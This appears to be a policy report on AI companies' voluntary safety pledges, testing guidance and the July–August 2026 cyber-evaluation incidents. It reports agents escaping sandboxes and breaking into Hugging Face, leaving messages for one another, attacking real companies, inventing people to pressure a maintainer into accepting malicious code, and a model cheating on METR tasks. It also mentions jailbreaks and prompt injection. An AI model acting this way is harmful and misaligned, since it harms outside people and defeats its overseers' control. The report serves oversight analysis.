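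For the first anniversary of the White House commitments, in July 2024, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming but less on public reporting and information sharing. These findings broadly agree with their own, although both relied on what the companies chose to reveal.

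### Better tests, weaker promises to stop

A company's safety framework is supposed to determine what the company does if it finds a dangerous capability in testing, but Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave this open. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

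The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers accepted that a young industry would do worse. But they calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. For governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, this ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. Immature science therefore can't explain most of the shortfall in governance, because other companies had already made the missing promises.

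The ceiling for setting and measuring acceptable risk was only 28%. The science may well be the obstacle here, since estimating the probability that a model will help someone build a biological weapon is much harder than appointing a risk officer.

The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. These changes also matter legally, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. A vague framework is harder to violate, so companies have a reason to make their promises less specific.

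By July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) had introduced a radio discussion of the Future of Life Institute's index. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if they came close to certain danger thresholds, not that they had given up on testing. Some of the companies had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

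The findings on testing were more favourable. The Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and used a diverse group of outside testers. It also praised Anthropic for solid tests of whether models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Neither company got more than a C+ in this area, and the reviewers wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards. Still, the leading companies were doing more testing, although they had scaled back their promises about how they would act on the results.

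It's hard to call this a broken pledge. The companies had promised at Seoul to respect risk thresholds that they set themselves, and a company that loosens its conditions before any model has met them hasn't released anything it promised to withhold. But the change makes the pledge much less valuable, because the people relying on it presumably expected the conditions to stay in place when they became inconvenient.

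The reviewers were harsher about some other companies, including xAI. They found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and said it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The index also seems to settle the disagreement over whether Z.ai had published a safety framework. The institute had listed one in November 2025, but in July 2026, well over a year after the Seoul deadline, it wrote that the company had none.

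The overall grades need careful interpretation. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. xAI fell from a D to an F with a score of 0.65, which was 0.05 short of a D-. The four companies that didn't answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) had the lowest scores. Companies with poor practices may prefer not to answer, but these four may also have lost marks for things they do but haven't published.

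Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The article also carried Mistral's reply that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models. Those customers can add their own safety controls, and outsiders can examine the models independently. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, which the institute was still asking for in 2026.

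The survey may have made companies somewhat more open. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition answered the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, although he is not a neutral judge of its influence.

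### Google and xAI publish late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But by then Google had opened the model to free users of its app. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release and fuller results, including tests of hacking ability, on 28 April.

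In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to the lack of information about who outside Google had tested the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. But Google also told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the March release.

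Google has a decent case that it kept to the wording of the pledges. The White House text set no deadline for the report, so Google kept that pledge, though slowly. Google says it assessed the risks before deployment, as Seoul required, and the Seoul wording on outside evaluations is loose enough to allow sending a model to a government institute late. The public can't determine whether Google finished the important tests before 25 March, because the only evidence is Google's own statement.

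The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose, since by late April the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for a month. The "experimental" label is also a problem. If a company can use it to postpone the safety report for a model already open to a mass audience, the company can decide for itself when its promise to report begins.

Wang and colleagues' scores offered little warning of the dispute. Google received six of seven points for public reporting, based on documents from before 2025. The one hint was that it lost a point for describing outside tests of Gemini without publishing their results, which is close to what the parliamentarians complained about a few months later.

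xAI's case involves a clearer deadline. After the company had missed its own date in May 2025 as well as the Seoul one, it published a *Risk Management Framework* dated 20 August 2025. That makes it about six months late by the Seoul deadline and three months late by xAI's own.

The later document is the closest thing to an answer from xAI, and it has some value. It appeared after The Midas Project publicised the missed date, but there's no good evidence that the publicity caused it. The gaps that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described in 2026 suggest that publishing a final framework didn't fix the underlying problem, because a threshold with no connection to release decisions does little to keep the promise xAI made at Seoul.

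### Nobody outside could check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 went better in several respects. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published the same day, contains results from UK AISI, CAISI and Irregular. UK AISI and CAISI, both government institutes, had tested the model before launch. OpenAI gave them one version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer dangerous requests.

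AISI used this access to test GPT-5.5 on its expert-level hacking tasks. The model succeeded at least once in five attempts on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and GPT-5.4 had never completed it.

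AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop criminals from using those abilities, which mattered because OpenAI was about to offer a version of this model to the public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method for getting around the safeguards in general, after six hours of expert work.

OpenAI responded that it had fixed the problem. It reported that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. But AISI couldn't test that configuration properly, so it couldn't verify the fix. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. He accepted that they might be robust, and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests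 and banning suspicious accounts.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a pledge here. It had promised to let governments test its models, and it did. No public commitment required it to let the testers return after it changed the safeguards, or to delay the release until they were satisfied. AISI's work was also useful, since it found a serious weakness while there was still time to act.

The pledge didn't cover retesting after a company had fixed the problems a tester found, which was when an independent check was most needed. Testers would normally want to check such fixes, especially for jailbreaks, because blocking one method doesn't show that a slightly different one will fail. A better pledge would give the outside tester access to the final configuration for a stated number of days, and would require the company to disclose at launch if the tester hadn't been able to verify it.

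The biology tests had a milder version of the same problem. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, evaluated versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. According to OpenAI, SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report differences if necessary. SecureBio also hadn't systematically examined whether users could get around the biological safeguards. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both limits, but the repeat tests would come only after people had begun using the model.

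### The company approves the tester's report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, illustrates what OpenAI's right to approve testers' publications means in practice, because METR explained the terms at the top of its report.

METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the finished model, its raw written reasoning, and a version of the model without the usual restrictions. It also answered questions about its internal practices. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post.

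METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information and wouldn't judge the conclusions. METR reported that it hadn't changed any conclusions or softened its tone because of the review. It also thought some review was reasonable, since companies will share more technical detail if they know a tester can't accidentally publish it. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

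This right was important because METR's test produced an unclear result. METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was above 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

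METR didn't regard any of these as a reliable measurement. It based its judgment that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had become public. OpenAI could therefore have stopped it from publishing the parts of its assessment that used OpenAI's private information, which were also the parts that outsiders were least able to reproduce.

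There's no sign that OpenAI misused its power to block publication. METR's published report openly describes the model's cheating and incidents inside OpenAI in which models had concealed misbehaviour. A company trying to suppress embarrassing findings would probably have removed those first. But the public sees only the reports that a company has approved. If a developer did block one, the tester might be unable to explain why, and protesting could reduce its chance of getting access to the next model.

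METR also doubted that this kind of test could be enough for future models, even if the tester could publish freely. GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model seemed to behave much better, it might be safer or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that outsiders can't tell which by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It still supported the arrangement with OpenAI as a way to try out how outside evaluation could work without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship.

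## Shared guidance on how to run dangerous-capability tests, 2024 to July 2026

The early pledges did not cover how to keep a test from causing harm, but companies and governments also published advice on running evaluations. Much of it came in practice statements, in which several organisations describe how to do a kind of work without necessarily promising to do it that way. Between July 2024 and July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published five documents relevant to high-risk evaluations, an international network of government institutes published two, and OpenAI published one for outside evaluators. These eight documents give detailed advice on measuring what a model can do, but much less on containing the model during the test.

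### Who wrote the guidance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 lists a board of one executive from each of the six companies. Its guidance therefore comes largely from the companies that would have to follow it.

The earliest of the five documents, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, appeared in July 2024 and drew on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts. Its six recommendations include consulting specialists, phrasing the same request in several ways, and testing a finished product with its safeguards as well as the underlying model. The Forum's reports on capability assessments (April 2025) and third-party assessments (August 2025) are much more detailed, but they mainly describe what members were doing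 or considering. In the August report, the Forum described these as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards".

The Frontier Model Forum followed with two shorter briefs in 2026: *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June.

The government network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science (NAAIMES). In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed and five on which they didn't. The American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,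 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), called this a "preliminary consensus". The network's first full best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July.

None of this guidance is binding. OpenAI's document, published in May 2026, probably has the most influence on its intended readers, because OpenAI decides who can test its unreleased models. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent, but doesn't say that evaluators who ignore the advice will lose access.

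### What the guidance contains on safety during a test

The table compares the eight documents on five matters that affect whether a test can hurt outsiders.

| Document | Binding? | Isolation | Internet access | Live monitoring | Stopping a test | Reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, early best practices, July 2024 | No, recommendations | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
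| Frontier Model Forum, capability assessments, April 2025 | No, describes practice | Sandboxes for threat simulations | Strict limits within those sandboxes | An option for some models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum, third-party assessments, August 2025 | No, describes practice | Security guarantees from assessors; secure test environments left to future work | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
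| UK AISI, network consensus, February 2026 | No, preliminary consensus | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum, incident brief, May 2026 | No, recommendations | Nothing | Nothing | Automated monitoring with manual review, as part of incident response | Containing incidents in general, nothing specific to tests | Precise reporting criteria; voluntary sharing of near-misses |
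| OpenAI, guidance for evaluators, May 2026 | No, recommendations and requests | Nothing | Only as a way for models to find answers | A footnote on unintended behaviour | Nothing | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum, security for AI agents, June 2026 | No, emerging practices | Sandboxing, for agents in ordinary use | Limits on outgoing traffic | Watching for unusual behaviour | A person can approve, redirect or take over | Logs for investigators, nothing on reporting |
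| NAAIMES, best practice, July 2026 | No, recommendations | Careful sandboxing, to prevent cheating | Disable where not essential, to prevent cheating | Scanning records for cheating, not necessarily live | Nothing | Nothing |

The June 2026 brief has the most useful advice on containment. It explains that sandboxing, limits on which files an agent can open, and rules on outgoing network traffic together determine what the agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum calls these controls deterministic, because a rule that blocks a connection works the same way every time, whatever the model does. A classifier that looks for suspicious behaviour is probabilistic and will miss some of it. The Forum therefore recommends keeping some firm limits outside the agent's reasoning, where nobody can remove them by manipulating the model.

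It also recommends asking a person to confirm risky or irreversible actions, but warns that users may click through these requests without reading them, which would create only an illusion of oversight. Evaluators would probably have the same problem if an agent asked them to approve every step of a long cyberattack.

But the Forum's brief is about agents that companies have "benignly deployed", such as an assistant that reads someone's email. The Forum explicitly treats the danger of criminals using agents for cyberattacks as a separate subject. A cyber evaluation fits neither description, because the testers mean well but deliberately tell the agent to attack.

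Some security practitioners warn of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get such an agent to send him the user's secrets. The Forum's brief discusses a proposal to deny agents at least one of the three. A test agent with open internet access but no private data could satisfy this rule and still attack a stranger's server. High-risk evaluations therefore also need safeguards that protect outsiders from the agent.

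There is a similar difference in the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report. The Forum wanted assessors to provide security guarantees, especially if they received models with reduced safeguards. It specifically listed data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls. These measures help stop testers from leaking a company's secrets, but they don't cover how to restrain the model.

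Most advice on monitoring concerns the accuracy of results. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples from every assessment for cheating, and NAAIMES recommends using AI models to scan transcripts, the records of what a model did. Testers can do both after a run has finished, when an agent may already have contacted someone outside the test. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that setups supporting longer tasks might change which unintended behaviours evaluators need to monitor, but does not elaborate.

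The April 2025 report goes a little further. For models that have become much more capable or might develop especially dangerous abilities, it says developers "may decide" to restrict access to essential staff until safeguards are in place and to confirm that monitoring covers all testing phases. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends giving designated people the authority to halt a model's training or release, but it doesn't mention halting a test.

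### Reporting accidents and near-misses

The May 2026 brief is the only one of the eight devoted to incidents. In it, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the voluntary exchange of safety information from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a government body after an event that meets set criteria. It also treats incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it, as a separate task that needs its own staff and preparation.

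The Forum makes a reasonable case against badly designed reporting rules. If the definition of an incident is too broad, officials may receive so many trivial reports that they overlook a serious one. If the deadline is too short, a company may have to explain an event before it understands the cause. The Forum also thinks near-misses are generally better shared voluntarily, because companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

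However, the brief doesn't offer a definition or a deadline that anyone could adopt, and it typically describes a company notifying a government. It's unclear how this would work when a government institute runs the test, as UK AISI did in July 2026. The brief lists "affected parties" among those involved in incident response but gives no advice on when testers should tell them.

Reporting near-misses only through voluntary channels can also leave out testers who need the warning. If an agent reaches an outside system but does no damage, other testers using the same setup need to hear about it before their agents do something worse. A channel limited to the Forum's six members wouldn't reach UK AISI, METR or the security firms that do much of the outside testing.

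Two months before the July incidents, the Forum wrote that norms for handling incidents would be hard to change once a major incident forced people to make decisions under pressure.

### Would the guidance have ruled out the risky setup?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests that combined lowered safeguards with open internet access. After its AI agents acted against outsiders, AISI wrote that these choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". AISI had an interest in presenting its setup as normal, but it also works with several leading developers and is well placed to know what is common practice.

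The existing guidance supported lowering safeguards for testing. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed keeping models that rarely refuse requests for use in tests as good practice, and suggested that developers might train these models further in the dangerous skill. The government network asked evaluators only to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

None of the eight documents directly recommends open internet access, but OpenAI's guidance gives testers a reason to allow it. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup to find out the most a model can do, with the tools a capable user would reasonably have. It calls avoidable underestimates of a model's ability a "measurement failure". A tester following this advice could easily conclude that cutting off internet access would make the test underestimate the model.

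The strongest argument that the guidance did rule out the setup is in the April 2025 report's discussion of threat simulations, a category that UK AISI's cyber ranges fit well. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that these tests should balance realism with security measures such as sandboxes, which it defined as spaces with "strict limitations on external access and impacts". An open connection is hard to reconcile with that definition.

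But the Forum gave sandboxes as one example of a suitable measure and didn't require them. It was also describing its members' practices, and UK AISI isn't a member. Elsewhere in the report, the Forum noted that a model will perform differently with internet access than without it, but it treated this as a problem for interpreting results and didn't advise testers on whether to allow access.

The July 2026 document from the NAAIMES network contains the most direct advice, which is to disable internet access "where not essential". NAAIMES recommends this to stop models from looking up answers, not to protect outsiders, and an evaluator who wants a realistic attack can argue that access is essential. The document does not cover tests of agents. For advice on configuring sandboxes, it refers readers to other sources, including a METR protocol and draft NIST guidance.

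That exclusion leaves out most high-risk cyber evaluations. The network started with automatically graded tests because new evaluators were likely to run those first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said further work would focus particularly on agents. This order made sense for teaching newcomers, but it delayed guidance on the more dangerous tests.

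A tester could therefore have used the common setup without clearly going against any of the eight documents. The Forum, at least, was aware of the danger, since its April 2025 report warned that models with autonomous capabilities might "take unanticipated actions even in controlled settings". The report gave this as a reason to test such models early in their development, which is good advice but makes containment during those tests more important.

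### What the Forum counts as results

The Forum doesn't appear to check whether its members follow its guidance. According to its annual report, companies must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute in order to join. The report describes no later review of members' testing and no penalty for ignoring the Forum's advice.

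Such a review would be difficult anyway. Much of the guidance describes what members already do and adds that developers "may" adapt it, so only very unusual conduct would violate it.

The annual report lists three main achievements: the Forum published its technical reports and briefs, helped allocate more than $10 million for safety research, and set up an agreement for members to share information. The research money was clearly useful, as it supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that evaluators can use to check whether a model gives practical help with laboratory work on viruses. But the report has no figures on how many members changed their testing because of the Forum's guidance, such as its advice on sandboxes.

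The information-sharing agreement that members signed in March 2025 is closer to a pledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients can use this information only for safety and security, including to improve evaluations and plan for incidents.

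In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that details of the agreement's "implementation and use are unclear". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, partly addressed this by reporting that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum's May brief added that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms. Neither document gives the number of items shared, names the companies that contributed, or describes a specific problem that a company fixed as a result.

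These statements are some evidence that members used the agreement. It's harder to say whether they complied with it, because the Forum says it "enables" companies to share, so a company that shared nothing might not have broken it.

The Forum could presumably publish yearly totals, the number of contributing companies, and the number of reports that led to a change, without revealing anything dangerous.

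It is also unclear whether the agreement covers testing accidents. If a model unexpectedly broke into an outside system, that would probably count as a dangerous capability. An evaluator's badly configured network is harder to place in any of the three categories, although other testers might learn more from it. The Forum planned to extend sharing beyond its members, starting with other AI companies rather than evaluators.

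### How far a young science excuses voluntary guidance

The main argument for keeping guidance voluntary is that nobody yet knows the best way to test these models. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum called AI safety measurement "relatively immature" and said there was little scientific consensus to draw on. Two years later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The Frontier Model Forum (2026) welcomed voluntary government guidelines on agent security and called such guidance essential for building trust in agents.

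A premature rule could do harm. Many scientists preregister their studies: they write down their methods and scoring before they begin, so that they can't adjust them later to get the result they want. NAAIMES considers this best practice for AI evaluations too. But the Frontier Model Forum argues that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only after they start running it. A strict rule could make them keep a bad design. Detailed rules written when evaluators treated models mostly as chatbots might also have suited today's agents poorly.

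This argument is much weaker for containment. The Frontier Model Forum itself wrote in June 2026 that an agent's execution environment and access to tools were "well-suited to conventional, deterministic controls", and that existing cybersecurity standards remained relevant. Network engineers already know how to restrict a connection. There is no need to settle how best to measure hacking ability before requiring that a named person approve internet access, that someone watch the run, and that the testers be able to stop it.

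How much access a realistic test needs is still partly a scientific question. An evaluator might reasonably let an agent download ordinary hacking tools but block all other connections, and experts could disagree about whether that distorts the score. But a rule could leave this choice to the evaluator and still require approval and supervision.

Voluntary guidance can also work well if companies follow it, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The Forum's April 2025 report, which includes a passage on sandboxes, would have read the same whether every member was already isolating its threat simulations or only one was.

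OpenAI's guidance would help a little because it calls for evaluators to disclose which tools a model had and which safeguards were active. Readers could then learn, for example, that a test used the open internet with the filters off. They still wouldn't learn who was monitoring the test or what would have led those people to stop it.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls third-party checks on whether companies conform to standards a "critical missing trust layer", and explains that OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation to write specifications that assessors can check against. For high-risk evaluations, someone would first have to write the standard, because the eight documents contain too few definite requirements on containment for an assessor to check.

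## The evaluation incidents of July and August 2026 and the pledges that followed

Between 21 July and 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during cyber evaluations. The early pledges did not specifically address this danger, and the published guidance barely covered it. Within weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and the testing firm Irregular promised to run such tests more safely.

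### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. The models could install software through an internal service but had no direct internet access. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, used them to get online, and searched for answers to their tasks. Around 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data.

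According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents that should have been working separately left messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were among the 198 (of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved.

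Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. One stopped to question whether the attack was allowed, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. The models' judgment therefore did little to protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages and noticed agents getting online without permission. The people who led the response to a related outage in early July didn't realize how significant this was, so OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on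 19 July, and the company connected the two the next day.

### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments that Irregular ran. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, so they didn't have to defeat any barrier to get out.

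In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It worked out that the company was real but continued, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest of these runs was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything.

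Other developers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got online during a test and that one had exploited a real website. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident. In a letter the next day, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

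Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. The firm blamed "human oversight" for the matching company name, since its staff had failed to find the real website when they chose the name. It said the attacks were hard to spot because a typical job involves thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This is a fair explanation of why reviewers missed the attacks, but not of why nobody checked the connection before the tests began.

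Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had described three. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also reported that Irregular wouldn't give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that several incidents can share a root cause and still be separate incidents, which Anthropic's account supports.

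### UK AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to what either model would do elsewhere. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the out-of-scope actions in one long sequence, and the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

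In that sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressed a real maintainer, who refused to accept it. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

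The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions were less serious. According to OpenAI, the model reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and it tried unsuccessfully to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI named several causes:

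- The agents were persistent, and kept looking for new routes when the intended one failed.
- The task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.
- The internet connection was open. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.
- AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alarm.
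- Nobody had told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, the technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor. AISI cautioned that the faulty prompt can't explain every case, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

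### Containment that failed and access that testers granted

ComplexDiscovery separated events that news coverage often treated as a single story about AI systems escaping. OpenAI's agents broke through its containment. At Irregular, the containment that Anthropic and OpenAI were relying on was missing. At UK AISI, agents misused a connection that the institute had deliberately given them.

AISI did isolate the agents from its own internal systems, and none of them tried to break in. The isolation protected AISI but not other people the agents could reach online. Willison was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the agents' network access, and he thought the result was predictable once AISI had also switched off the safeguards.

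The three incidents required different remedies. OpenAI needed stronger barriers, while Irregular needed someone to confirm before each test that the connection was closed. AISI needed someone to decide whether open access was worth the risk and to limit where agents could go. A promise to make sandboxes harder to escape would therefore not have prevented AISI's incident.

Live monitoring that could stop a run might have limited the damage in all three cases, whether the agent had broken out, found an open connection or received one from its testers. OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring to these tests, and AISI had only general security alerts. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

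### What the four organisations promised

The table applies the seven features of a checkable pledge to the first set of promises from each organisation.

| Feature | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | OpenAI, 4 August | Irregular, 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Anthropic | UK AISI | OpenAI, though a meeting needs other participants | Irregular |
| What act | Release a transcript, expand monitoring, check vendors more rigorously | Restrict internet access, monitor tests live, redesign tests | Review its approach to third-party testing, convene outside groups | Publish a white paper, strengthen its test environments |
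| Which models or tests | One Mythos 5 run for the transcript, evaluations in general for the rest | Mainly cyber ranges | Third-party tests and "high-risk evaluations" | Its own evaluations |
| By when | "Within the next week" for the transcript, no date for the rest | No date | "In the coming weeks" | No date |
| What evidence it will publish | The transcript | Unspecified further findings | None | The white paper |
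| Who checks | METR for the incidents, still under discussion | METR for the incident, scope unsettled | Nobody | Nobody |
| What happens on failure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

UK AISI's promises match the causes it identified particularly well. It said it was building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges and would require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It also said it was introducing monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions during a test, and adding checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route. AISI already used such network controls in its other evaluations, so the scope of that promise is fairly clear.

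But AISI gave no date for finishing any of this, so it could still lack live monitoring a year later and truthfully say it was working on it. AISI also intended to have METR conduct an independent review. The two were still discussing the scope, so it was unclear whether METR would examine only the incident or also check that the new controls worked.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing and to work with others on safer ways to run high-risk evaluations, including by convening national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies. It gave the timing of both the review and the convening as "in the coming weeks".

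These promises require very little. OpenAI could keep the first by reviewing its approach and deciding to change nothing. A single meeting would probably satisfy the promise to convene. OpenAI introduced its list of groups with "such as", so it didn't commit to inviting any particular one. It also didn't promise to publish the review's conclusions, the attendees' names, or any practices they agreed on.

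OpenAI had given the same rough timeframe in July, when it promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident "in the coming weeks". It published that report on 26 August, at most about five weeks later. By that standard, the review and the meeting were due by around the second week of September. Unlike the report's publication, a private review and a closed meeting could take place without outsiders ever knowing.

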